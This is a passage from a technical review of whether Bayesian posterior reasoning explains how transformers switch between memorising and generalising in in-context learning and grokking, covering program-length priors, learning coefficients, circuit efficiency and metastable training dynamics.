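The remaining possibility is that training does not follow the posterior closely enough for the prediction to hold. Raventós and colleagues call networks above the threshold non-Bayesian because their predictions depart from the Bayesian average over the training tasks. For Carroll and colleagues, the training process itself may be non-Bayesian, because it fails to move to the solution that a posterior over weights would eventually prefer.

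### Changing the rules while keeping their number fixed

Carroll and colleagues' predictions depend on M, but later experiments show that other properties of the training rules also affect whether a network memorises them. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers on three sets of 256 rules. Every set had zero mean and equal variance in all directions. The sets differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which is zero for a Gaussian distribution and here measures how far each set departs from a Gaussian.

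With ordinary random rules, the network approached ridge and then started to memorise. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the fourth cumulant to 30% of its usual size, memorisation started later. When they set it to zero, the network stayed close to ridge throughout training. The loss of dMMSE differed only slightly between the sets of rules, so the loss gap does not explain the delay.

They explain this by writing dMMSE as a sum of polynomials in the inputs. The terms of degree three and below depend only on simple statistics of the training rules and together approximate ridge. Higher-degree terms depend on finer statistics, such as the fourth cumulant, and make the predictor favour the particular rules in the training set. A network that learns the lower-degree terms first therefore resembles ridge partway through learning dMMSE.

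Turnbull and Simon derived this for kernel regression, which uses fixed features and so cannot develop separate circuits for the two predictors, yet still passes through a ridge-like phase. In another experiment, they trained a network with fixed random features on only four rules of three numbers each, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction. The network predicted new rules almost perfectly and had not memorised the four after a billion training sequences.

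How widely the training rules are spread also matters. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained transformers on rules from a cap-shaped part of a sphere. With a small cap, they learned a specialised solution that failed outside it. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, they learned a solution that worked over the whole sphere, regardless of the number of dimensions.

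A Bayesian account could accommodate Turnbull and Simon's result by adding intermediate solutions, each with its own loss and λ. Removing the fourth cumulant would then eliminate the gain in fit from an early step towards memorisation. But it would barely change the large loss gap between ridge and full dMMSE, so given enough data, the posterior would still move to dMMSE without any intermediate step. The transformer stayed near ridge, which suggests that gradient training depends on improvements along the way. Comparing only two free energies leaves these out.

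## Fitting the posterior odds to what transformers predict

A Bayesian learner with 128 training tasks would switch from ridge to dMMSE in fewer than 200 steps by the previous section's estimate, but the transformer kept improving on new rules until step 14,700. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, accounts for such differences by letting evidence build up more slowly than in standard Bayesian updating. They fit a formula for the posterior log-odds to transformers' outputs without looking at the weights. The approach, called rational analysis, comes from cognitive science. Researchers assume that a learner does as well as it can given its data and limitations, then check whether its behaviour matches.

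### Three tasks, each with two ideal predictors

As before, M is the number of training tasks. The memorising predictor assumes that only those tasks exist, while the generalising predictor allows for any task from the distribution they came from.

- **Balls and urns.** Each of M urns holds k types of ball in its own random proportions. The network sees balls drawn from one urn, with replacement, and predicts the next. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each type and divides by the number of draws plus k. After 12 draws from an urn with 8 types, 5 of them red, it gives red a probability of 6/20. The memorising predictor averages over the M urns in the same way that dMMSE averages over the training rules.
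- **Linear regression.** The two predictors are ridge and dMMSE.
- **Classification.** Each of M items is a random vector with a label of 0 or 1. The network sees noisy copies of some items with their labels, then an unlabelled noisy copy of one of them. The generalising predictor copies the label of the closest match in the sequence. The memorising predictor ignores the sequence and looks the item up among the M it has stored.

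Wurgaft and colleagues varied the context length, the number of dimensions and the width of the feedforward layers. For each configuration, they trained 11 small transformers with M between 4 and 4,096, mostly for 100,000 steps. This gave 72 maps of how behaviour depends on M and on the training step.

They locate a network between the two predictors by its **relative distance**:

½ × [1 + (distance to generalising − distance to memorising) / distance between the two]

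This is 0 for a network that matches the generalising predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorising predictor.

Their model of the network is a mixture:

prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

The posterior probability of the memorising predictor is p = 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)), so log-odds of −2 and 2 give it weights of 12% and 88% respectively. Each predictor already averages over tasks within a sequence, so the mixture adds a second level of Bayesian averaging.

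### Discounted evidence and a program-length prior

In textbook Bayesian inference, the log posterior odds after N examples are N Δℓ plus the log prior odds. Wurgaft and colleagues change both terms. They use N for the number of training steps, not the sample size n.

The first change concerns evidence. Networks' losses often approach their final value as a power law, with an excess of A/N^α after N steps. Adding up this excess over training gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), for α between 0 and 1. Dividing by the loss that an ideal Bayesian learner would remove in one update gives an effective number of examples:

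N_eff = γ N^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, a hundred times more training provides only ten times more evidence.

This derivation is loose because it uses the same γ for both predictors, even though γ equals A divided by a predictor's loss and the two losses differ. If each predictor had its own γ, multiplying N_eff by the loss would cancel the loss, and the data would favour neither predictor. The formula is therefore better treated as a proposal whose support depends on how well it fits the transformers' predictions.

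The second change concerns the prior. A standard prior from algorithmic information theory gives each predictor a probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of its shortest program in bits. Wurgaft and colleagues replace K with K^β to allow for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The log-odds of memorising over generalising become

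log-odds = γ N^(1−α) Δℓ − ΔK^β

where ΔK^β stands for log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), a difference of two powers.

No algorithm can compute K exactly, so they estimate it by file compression:

1. Write each predictor as Python code and strip out comments and spare whitespace.
2. Add any tables of numbers that it needs, stored as successive differences.
3. Compress the bundle with four standard programs and take the smallest result.

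The memorising predictor's file includes a table of training tasks, so it grows with M, while the generalising predictor's file contains only code. The estimate excludes the software library that both use.

The strength of the prior depends heavily on the exponent β. If the two files take 16,000 and 2,000 bits, the penalty on memorising is about 9,700 nats with β = 1 but only 57 nats with β = 0.5.

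Textbook Bayesian inference sets α = 0 and β = 1, so every example counts in full and the prior's strength is fixed before any data arrives. Here, the fit determines both how much each step of training counts and how strongly the prior favours short programs.

### How well the formula fits

For each map, Wurgaft and colleagues chose the α, β and γ that brought the mixture closest to the transformers' predictions on 80% of the combinations of M and training step, and held out the other 20% to check the fit. Each map thus uses three fitted values to cover checkpoints from 11 training runs. An earlier method that fits the mixing weight separately at every point would need more than 900 values for many of the maps.

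| Setting | Average match with the transformers' predictions | Correlation of p with relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | R² of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Balls and urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

The fit did not use the relative distances, so the last column is a separate check.

The formula needs all three constants. Without β, the complexity penalty is far too strong, and without α, the mixture shifts to memorising much too early. An unmodified Bayesian learner with a program-length prior is therefore a poor model of these networks.

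### The predicted switching time

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of steps at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = [ΔK^β / (γ Δℓ)]^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, the exponent is 2, so doubling the ratio of complexity to loss gap quadruples the switching time. Without the discount, it would only double, and with α = 0.75 it would rise sixteenfold.

Adding training tasks lengthens the memorising program and shrinks the loss gap, and the exponent amplifies both effects. The formula therefore predicts that N* grows faster than linearly with M. To test this in balls and urns, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The switching times did grow faster than linearly and mostly followed the formula, but the last two, which matter most for extrapolating to larger M, came later than predicted.

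Wurgaft and colleagues link this delay to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. According to the formula, p should eventually reach 1 whenever memorising has the lower loss, but with a constant learning rate the relative distance often levelled off below 1. Gradually reducing the rate, known as annealing, brought several runs closer to the predicted curve. They loosely compare this to a classic result on random sampling, in which slow cooling makes the sampler more likely to reach the best state.

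Annealing the learning rate was not a reliable remedy. In linear regression, it worked when the rate first rose over 500 steps but failed when that warm-up lasted 5,000 steps. In balls and urns, its effect faded in longer runs. The formula has no term for the learning rate, so it can't explain these results.

### Wider networks memorise more

Networks with wider feedforward layers switched to memorising at higher values of M. When Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula separately at each width, β fell roughly exponentially as width increased. They suggest that larger models penalise complexity less.

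Small changes in β have large effects. For the two file sizes above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the penalty from 57 nats to 19. With α = 0.5 and the other quantities unchanged, the switch would happen about nine times sooner.

But the networks' behaviour does not show that width acts through the prior. A wider network might also learn its table of tasks faster, and fitting a formula without a separate term for memorising speed could then give a lower β.

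### Do networks trained on many tasks ever switch?

Raventós and colleagues reported that, above the task-diversity threshold, more training brings a network closer to ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues consider this claim refuted. In their regression networks with 256 and 512 tasks, the distance to ridge shrank, but the distance to dMMSE shrank faster, so the relative distance kept rising.

Both observations can hold at once. Suppose ridge and dMMSE are 0.5 apart, and a network's distance to ridge falls from 0.3 to 0.2 while its distance to dMMSE falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The network has moved closer to both predictors and is still nearer to ridge, but its relative distance has risen from 0.2 to 0.3. The measurements therefore show that the network does not move only towards ridge, but they do not show that it will eventually leave ridge.

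Wurgaft and colleagues think the switch is likely at every M they examined, though it may take a very long time. Their formula has no limit on capacity, so any positive loss gap eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. Gibson and colleagues, however, found signs of such a limit in their Markov-chain networks. The two sets of regression experiments also used very different networks. The threshold for Raventós and colleagues' eight-layer transformer was above 16,000 tasks, so slow memorisation at 512 tasks in a much smaller network is weak evidence of what that transformer would do.

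### How much a good fit shows

Much of the agreement follows from the choice of predictors. Earlier work had already found that networks resemble these two, and the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. That leaves one weight to explain, which rises with training and falls with M. Many smooth formulas with three adjustable constants might fit that pattern. The ablations removed constants from this formula but did not compare it with an equally flexible one, such as a formula based on learning speed.

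The held-out points come from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they test interpolation more than extrapolation. The formula also doesn't apply at the very start of training, when it would predict that an untrained network generalises perfectly, so Wurgaft and colleagues apply it only once some mixture of the two predictors comes close to the network's output. The fit covers only sequences from the training tasks. They leave new tasks, where generalising and memorising have the most different consequences, for future work.

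Wurgaft and colleagues corrected three of the classification maps by hand, multiplying the size of the generalising code by five. With 16-dimensional items and few tasks, the two programs compressed to about the same size and had similar losses, so the formula gave memorising little advantage, but the transformers strongly tended to memorise. Even after the correction, the formula gave memorising too little weight in places. Comparing an item with others in the sequence takes only a few lines of Python, but seems to be much harder for a transformer to learn than a short list. The researchers call the link between program length and complexity for a transformer a crucial limitation.

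Predictions with no fitted constants are a harder test. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, study the same balls-and-urns task and describe such fits as phenomenological. They derive how much data each predictor requires. M urns with k types of ball have M(k − 1) free proportions, and each costs an ideal Bayesian learner ½ log n. From n training sequences of T draws each, its average excess loss per draw over the memorising predictor is therefore about

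M(k − 1) / (2nT)

With 512 urns, 32 types and 128 draws per sequence, a learner has 15,872 proportions to estimate, and 12,800 sequences reduce the excess loss to about 0.005 nats. The generalising predictor depends almost linearly on the counts, so for k types it requires estimating only about k² numbers, however many urns there are. With enough urns, a learner can therefore learn this predictor before it learns the proportions in each urn.

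Transformers matched both predictions. Their losses for different values of M, k, T and n fell on the same curve when plotted against the number of training draws per free proportion.

In this work, n is the number of training sequences, and the excess loss falls at the full Bayesian rate. This suggests that the discount in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula reflects how slowly training steps extract evidence rather than a general inability of transformers to use their data.

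Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, also calculate a Bayesian predictor's behaviour before measuring the network's. They trained transformers on Markov chains, then shuffled the token labels in the test sequences. The theory predicted a remaining excess loss of 2.237 bits per token, and the transformer's was 2.309. When they replaced two hidden components of a chain midway through a sequence, the predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits and the transformer's was 0.350. These results support the generalising predictor as a description of what transformers learn. They don't test the switch to memorising, because every training sequence came from a freshly drawn chain, which left no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

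### Program length compared with the learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues' log-odds for the same choice between predictors use λ.

| | With λ | With program length |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | n Δℓ − Δλ log n | γ N^(1−α) Δℓ − ΔK^β |
| Evidence | each example counts in full | later steps count for less |
| Penalty during training | grows with log n | stays fixed |
| How researchers estimate complexity | sampling weights near a trained solution | compressing code and tables |
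| Constants fitted to behaviour | none | three |

The penalties behave differently because λ log n takes into account that more data justifies storing each number more precisely, while a compressed file stores its table at a fixed precision.

The program-length version has the practical advantage that researchers can calculate K for an ideal predictor without finding a network that implements it, whereas λ̂ requires a trained network. The memorising program also keeps growing with M, but Carroll and colleagues' λ̂ for dMMSE levelled off above M = 32 and could not account for the almost fivefold delay at M = 128. If α and β were both 0.5, a table four times as long would roughly double K_mem^β. Combined with a loss gap a fifth smaller, this would delay the switch by a factor of (2/0.8)², or about six. Nobody fitted these exponents to Carroll and colleagues' networks, so they show only that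 the formula can produce delays of this size.

The drawback of K is that it doesn't depend on the architecture. The same Python file describes dMMSE for a network of any width or depth, so β has to account for every difference between networks. In the λ version, those differences would change λ itself. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest replacing their simple power of K with such an architecture-dependent measure.

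### Simplicity in the next-token loss

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, find that the training objective itself favours simplicity. They start from **prequential coding**, a way of compressing a dataset in which a learner predicts each item from the ones before it. An item with predicted probability q takes −log₂ q bits, so the total code length is the sum of next-token losses over the sequence, which transformer training minimises. For a Bayesian learner, this total is the free energy in bits.

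As with the coin of unknown bias, poor early predictions lengthen the code. Training on next-token loss therefore favors networks that infer simple models from short contexts.

As a control, they trained the same architecture to predict labels that had already appeared in the context, a task that rewards only fit. On noisy points from a line or a cubic, the control fitted high-degree polynomials that followed the noise, while the ordinary version fitted simpler curves. The difference was largest for short contexts and disappeared for long ones, where fit dominates the code length.

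A model trained on a suitable objective can still be a poor learner. On a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind, a network trained separately on each dataset by SGD outperformed the transformer when there were many examples, because the transformer underfitted. GPT-4 did worse on this task than a baseline that predicts the label frequencies in the context.

Wurgaft and colleagues cite this work as arriving at a similar trade-off, but the complexity here is that of the model a network infers within one sequence, not that of the network's weights. On the training tasks, dMMSE has a lower next-token loss than ridge, so its prequential code is shorter and it always does better on the objective. A complete code would also have to describe the learner, including dMMSE's table of tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues include this description length in their theory, but next-token loss does not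 penalise it directly. An initial preference for ridge must therefore come from something else, such as a bias in how training sets the weights.

### More than two predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues expect their model to extend easily to Markov chains, where earlier work had found four predictors. Two of these use only how often each state occurs, and the other two use which state follows which. Each pair has one predictor that memorises and one that generalises.

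In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Wurgaft's, nearly all the networks began by generalising from state frequencies. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, at first using frequencies and gradually using transitions. Networks trained on more chains jumped to generalising from transitions. A mixture of four predictors could describe these stages, but it would need a log-odds formula for each additional predictor.

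Near the boundary, a single formula would also miss differences between runs. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains from different starting weights. Some soon learned to generalise from transitions, but others still had not after 50,000 steps. The ideal predictors' losses and program lengths were the same in every run, so the formula would assign every network the same mixture at a given step. Gibson and colleagues attribute the split to a race between circuits, and they moved the boundary by slowing one circuit's learning. That intervention changes neither Δℓ nor K, so the formula could account for the shift only if its constants were refitted.

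## Grokking: moving to a simpler solution late in training

The regression transformers of the previous sections move from a general rule to memorised tasks. In grokking, a network does the reverse, first memorising its training examples and finding a general rule much later. The posterior log-odds explain why such a network ends up with the general rule, but not why it memorises first.

### Modular addition

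Power and colleagues first reported the effect on tasks such as addition modulo a prime number p, where sums wrap around to zero at p. With p = 97, for example, 95 + 5 gives 3. There are 97², or 9,409, pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on some of them, and its accuracy on the rest shows whether it has learned to add.

*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) measured the delay in a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the pairs. Each step used all of these training pairs, and the optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The network had memorised its training pairs by about step 250, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until about step 8,900, then jumped to almost 100%. With half the pairs to train on, the jump came at about step 1,250.

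Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how such a network adds after its test accuracy jumps. It uses trigonometric functions at a few "key frequencies", a method that works for every pair of numbers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) recount in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that this mechanism grows smoothly and keeps strengthening long after training accuracy is perfect. The network therefore changes more gradually inside than its test accuracy suggests.

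### Why the log-odds give no reason to memorise first

The memorising solution has to store an answer for every training pair, so suppose that it is the complex solution and the general rule is the simple one. If both fit the training data equally well, the loss gap is zero and, to leading order,

log-odds = −Δλ log n

This is negative at every n above 1, so the general rule is always favored and there is no crossover. With Δλ = 20 and Yang's 2,823 training pairs, it is favored by 159 nats.

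A small remaining loss gap does not explain why memorising comes before the general rule in grokking. If the memorising solution fits slightly better, the general rule comes first and memorising later, as in the standard case. If the general rule fits slightly better, both the loss and complexity terms favour it at every sample size n. Memorising would come first only if it were the simpler solution and the general rule were the more accurate one. Lower-order terms could favour the memorising solution at a particular n, but they cannot make the preference change partway through a run in which n is constant.

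The free energy formula compares solutions by their average loss over the data distribution. A memorising network does badly on this measure because it fails on pairs outside its training set. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore study the loss on the fixed training set, so that λ describes the volume of weights that fit those examples. They use λ to determine which solution has higher posterior probability, and treat the timing of the move to that solution as dependent on the optimiser.

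### Does complexity fall during grokking?

Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with squaring units on addition modulo 53, from 100 random starts, and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate λ̂ peaked before the networks generalised, then fell while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed and training accuracy hardly changed. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, followed a similar path until grokking was over, then rose again while λ̂ kept falling to a plateau. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the networks were still becoming simpler while the loss grew steeper in the directions that still mattered.

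These measurements are the best evidence that the later solution is the simpler one, although estimates of λ from the middle of training have the problems described earlier. The formulas in the same work do not confirm this ranking. They give a λ of at most ½pK for the memorising solution, where K is the number of hidden units, and ½K(3p − 1) for the generalising solution. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, that is at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, which would make the memorising solution the simpler one.

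The two numbers are not comparable, however, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights, while the generalising formula covers both layers. The generalising formula also assumes that the solution has no special structure, so a trained network can have a lower λ than it predicts. The final λ̂ grew linearly with both p and K, as the generalising formula predicts. Networks of every width generalised, so the growth with K shows that the wider networks were not just the smaller solution with unused units added.

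### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues explain grokking with a different measure of complexity. They call a mechanism inside the network a circuit, and a circuit is **efficient** if it produces large logits (the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities) from small weights. Even at 100% training accuracy, larger logits lower the loss slightly by making the correct answers more probable. But weight decay penalises large weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, the network can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the other.

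Weight decay pushes training away from the memorising solution even when the generalising solution has almost the same data loss. Since weight decay acts like a Gaussian prior, the generalising solution's advantage comes from the prior density at the two solutions, not from λ. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) argues that weight size is an inadequate proxy for complexity.

Explaining the delay also requires assuming that the network learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. Varma and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which gradient descent adjusts the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one general and one memorised. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation showed grokking. When both were equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, and when the general table was less efficient, it never took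 over. The simulation shows that these differences in efficiency and speed are enough to produce grokking, but the speed difference was built in, and Varma and colleagues leave open why general circuits develop more slowly.

Their theory's more distinctive prediction is a **critical dataset size**, below which memorising is more efficient than learning a general rule. This is because a network needs larger weights to memorise each additional example while producing the same logits, whereas a general rule already covers that example. To check this premise, they trained some networks on random labels, which have no general rule to learn, and others on enough data to make them rely almost entirely on the trigonometric method. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but the generalising networks did not.

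The reversal experiment, called **ungrokking**, started with a network that had learned addition modulo 113 from all 12,769 pairs, then continued training it on only a subset. If the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to near zero. The final accuracy changed sharply at a particular subset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay tested. The theory also predicts that this size doesn't depend on weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which is more efficient.

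Ungrokking is strong evidence that training compares the two solutions in some way. The memorising circuit had no head start here, since the network already answered every pair in the subset correctly with the general rule, and training still abandoned it. Learning speed alone would not explain that. A version of the argument with λ would predict the same reversal if the memorising solution's λ grows with the dataset and starts out below that of the general rule. (A later section discusses how changing the data can decide between solutions with equal loss.)

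Near the critical dataset size, networks can generalise only partially. Among 200 networks trained on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with intermediate test accuracy long after memorising their training data, and one of them reached 83%. Varma and colleagues call this **semi-grokking** and attribute it to two circuits of similar strength. Comparing two separate regions of weight space does not describe such a network well, because the network uses both circuits at once.

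The theory's main weakness is that it relies on weight decay. Networks can grok without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent has some other bias with a similar effect, which would add to the effect of weight decay.

### Sharp transitions in the amount of data

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) give a fully Bayesian theory in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*. They train networks with weight decay and added noise until the weights follow the posterior, so the result depends on sample size, noise and network width, but not on training time.

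In Rubin and colleagues' first model, the target has a linear part and a weaker cubic part. Lowering the assumed noise in the answers has much the same effect as adding data. As the noise variance fell below about 0.18, an ensemble of 200 networks began to learn the cubic part, and the change became sharper as the model was scaled up. For modular addition, they solved their equations numerically with p = 401. Between noise variances of about 0.227 and 0.175, they found a mixed phase in which only some hidden units have specialised in the task, which they compare to water droplets forming in vapour.

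This is a first-order transition, like the jump to copying in attention layers. The result shows that the preferred internal representation can change abruptly with the amount of data, but it does not explain why a network trained on a fixed dataset first spends thousands of steps in another state. The modular-addition theory includes every pair in the data, so there are no unseen pairs on which a memorising network could fail. Rubin and colleagues also replace sums over examples with integrals, which they acknowledge removes the gap between training and test performance.

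*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests whether ordinary training produces a true phase transition or just a steep, smooth change. In physics, a true transition becomes sharper as the system grows. The researchers used the prime p as the system's size and trained 50 transformers for each of 130 combinations of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. They measured how strongly the variation in the hidden representations was concentrated in five directions.

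The change became sharper with larger p. Curves for different primes crossed when the training set contained about 39% of the pairs, or 42% in a follow-up with larger primes. The variation between runs kept growing with p, which is evidence against a smooth change. It is still unclear whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it is at the two largest primes, but the networks near the boundary did not split into the two groups expected if two distinct states coexist.

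These boundaries are far above the critical size in Varma and colleagues' experiments, which they put below 1,500 pairs, or 12% of the total. Both the networks and the training times differed. Bi and colleagues stopped at 40,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' runs went on for millions of passes through the data. The higher boundaries may partly reflect how much data a network needs to generalise in the time allowed, rather than which solution it would eventually reach.

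### Trapped behind a barrier

In a first-order physical transition, a system can stay in its old state after another has become preferable. Very pure water, for instance, can remain liquid below its freezing point until a chance fluctuation starts a crystal. Such a state is **metastable**. If random motion has to carry the system over a barrier, the average waiting time follows the Arrhenius law:

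waiting time ∝ exp(barrier height / temperature)

For SGD, the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as the temperature, because larger steps and smaller batches both make training noisier. A barrier around the memorising solution would explain the delay in grokking without changing the log-odds.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately created this situation in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, using a linear network with three weight matrices, 170 weights and two features to learn. With weight decay, learning a small amount of a new feature increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the total loss has to rise before it can fall. They placed the network in a state where it had learned only one feature, and it stayed there for about 5,500 passes through the data before it escaped. A network that started with neither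 feature needed more than 10,000.

When they varied the learning rate over a tenfold range, the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with inverse temperature (R² = 0.991). This fit implies a barrier of 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space. In another run with only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 passes and then dropped abruptly, as in grokking.

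These experiments show that a barrier can produce a long delay and a sudden improvement, but networks that started from ordinary random weights were not trapped and learned both features in about ten passes. The linear network also has no memorising solution. Ersoy and Wiesner acknowledge that the word "grokking" may cover several mechanisms. The exponential law is also uncertain for SGD. It assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, and *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which the escape rate instead follows a power law in the learning rate.

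### Predicting the delay from free energy

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tried to connect the waiting time to λ. Its hypothesis keeps the exponential form of the Arrhenius law but replaces the barrier with the difference in free energy between the memorising and the generalising network. The paper tested this on 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53 with 40% of the pairs. Among the 168 that grokked, the logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as the estimated free energy difference rose, but R² was low.

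Lakkapragada considers this result consistent with the hypothesis, but it is weak support. The printed formula implies a positive slope unless one reverses the sign of the free energy difference. Leaving out the 332 networks that did not grok probably also removes the longest delays. More fundamentally, the drop on the far side of a barrier does not determine the barrier's height, so a small drop can lie behind a high barrier. Lakkapragada did not measure a barrier and leaves that to future work.

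A second test used 60 of the small autoencoders whose features form polygons. The slope was positive this time, but a different way of detecting transitions made it negative, so Lakkapragada calls the test inconclusive.

Separate checks of λ̂ also gave mixed results. For linear networks of limited rank, the estimates followed the theoretical curve fairly closely. For polynomials of increasing degree, which are regular models, they fell below the expected half a unit per coefficient. This may be because high powers of a number between −1 and 1 are mostly close to zero, so their coefficients can vary almost freely at the tolerances the sampler uses. Lakkapragada suggests instead that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes different coefficients equivalent, but this cannot be right because two polynomials that agree on an interval have the same coefficients.

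### Slow drift without a barrier

Yang's networks provide a direct test of noise-driven escape because they were trained on the whole training set at every step, so there was no sampling noise to carry a network over a barrier. They still grokked, at a time that depended strongly on weight decay.

| Weight decay | Average step at which networks generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0.2 | 88,033 |
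| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.7 | 16,633 |
| 1.0 | 8,900 |

Each average covers three runs. The delay was roughly proportional to weight decay to the power −1.23. This power law fitted much better than the exponential form expected for escape over a barrier. A steady drift would give a power close to −1. At a weight decay of 1.0 and Yang's learning rate of 0.001, AdamW shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step unless the gradient opposes it. At a weight decay of 0.1, this shrinkage is ten times slower.

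Three networks without weight decay did not generalise within 50,000 steps. Yang takes this as evidence that they need weight decay to generalise, but networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 0.2 had not generalised by then either, so the runs were too short to show that weight decay is necessary.

Yang's own explanation is that the network sits near a saddle point, where some direction lowers the loss but progress along it is slow at first. The evidence is an instability that a statistical probe of the hidden representations detected at around step 37. The instability appeared in every run, including those without weight decay, so it does not by itself determine when a network will grok.

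Another proposal relies on noise but not on a barrier. *How to explain grokking* (2024) describes the weights with zero training loss as a landscape of narrow ravines and wide valleys. A memorising network starts in a ravine and wanders at random until it reaches a valley, where the general rule lies. The distance it covers is proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so if the paths to memorising and generalising are similarly long, grokking should take about the square of the number of steps that memorising takes. This matches a simulation in which memorising took about a thousand steps and grokking about a million. It does not match Yang's networks. They memorised in about 250 to 275 steps whether weight decay was 1.0 or 0.3, but the time to generalise changed more than fourfold between the two settings.

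*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare grokking to the slow settling of glass. They treat training loss as energy and estimate how many weight settings are available at each level of loss and accuracy. Generalising settings filled a much larger volume than memorising ones, which agrees with the Bayesian preference for the general rule. On the path from memorising to generalising settings, training loss fell steadily and the number of accessible settings did not collapse, so they found no barrier between the two. Networks trained with AdamW nevertheless stayed among the poorly generalising settings for a long time.

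## How far gradient training behaves like Bayesian inference

A posterior depends only on the data, the model and the prior, but the outcome of a training run also depends on where the weights start, which paths they can take, how noisy the steps are and when training stops. During grokking, for example, the log-odds favour the general rule from the start, yet a network can take thousands of steps to reach it.

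### Sample size and training time

Most networks train repeatedly on a fixed dataset. Yang's grokking networks trained on the same pairs at every step, so their posterior did not change when they went from memorising the pairs to generalising.

When gradient descent trains on fixed data, training time partly substitutes for a growing sample. For a single weight that starts at 0 and has loss ½k(w − w*)², t small steps of size η cover a fraction 1 − exp(−kηt) of the distance to w*. With a standard normal prior and n examples, the posterior mean lies at a fraction nk/(1 + nk) of that distance. Both fractions rise from 0 to 1, fastest in directions where the loss is steep. With k = 0.1, gradient descent has covered 63% of the distance at ηt = 10, and the posterior mean is 50% of the way at n = 10.

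So ηt can stand in for n when the loss is a bowl with one minimum. If the loss has two separate minima, training with small steps takes the weight to the minimum of whichever bowl it started in, however long it runs. But the posterior can still jump to the other minimum as n grows.

In single-pass training every step brings new examples, so n and t grow together. But the weights carry over from the previous step, so they are not a fresh draw from each new posterior. How much evidence a training step adds depends on the learning-rate schedule. Suppose SGD estimates the mean of a stream of numbers with variance σ². With a constant learning rate η, each new number x changes the estimate w to (1 − η)w + ηx, so the influence of old numbers fades. The variance of the estimate settles at ησ²/(2 − η). For η = 0.01 this is σ²/199, so even after a million numbers the estimate is only as precise as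 an average of 199. If the learning rate instead falls as 1/t, SGD computes the exact average of all the numbers so far.

Levine notes that Khan and Rue derived SGD, along with many other optimisers, as an approximation to a single Bayesian update rule. The rule reduces to plain gradient descent when one fixes the spread of the distribution over weights and evaluates the gradient only at its centre. This approximation ignores the volume of good weights around the centre, and λ enters the free energy through that volume.

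### Moving between regions

A posterior assigns probability to all regions of weight space, whether or not a path of low loss connects them, but SGD has to pass through the weights in between to get from one region to another. This may be why Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon during training.

Barriers also slow algorithms designed to sample the posterior. These algorithms use n times the average loss, so the height of a barrier grows with the number of examples, n. In the earlier worked example, the complex solution becomes more probable than the simple one at 9,118 examples. If every path between them climbs 0.01 nats above the simple solution's loss, the barrier at that dataset size is 91 nats high. By the Arrhenius law, the waiting time to cross it then contains a factor of about 10³⁹. At 1,000 examples the factor would be only 22,000, but the simple solution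 would still have the higher posterior probability. More data makes the complex solution more probable but also makes the crossing slower.

The temperature of SGD, its learning rate divided by its batch size, does not depend on n, so the same barrier in the average loss should delay SGD about as much on a large dataset as on a small one. Even when both methods have to cross the same barrier, they can take very different amounts of time to cross it.

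### SGD noise and Langevin noise

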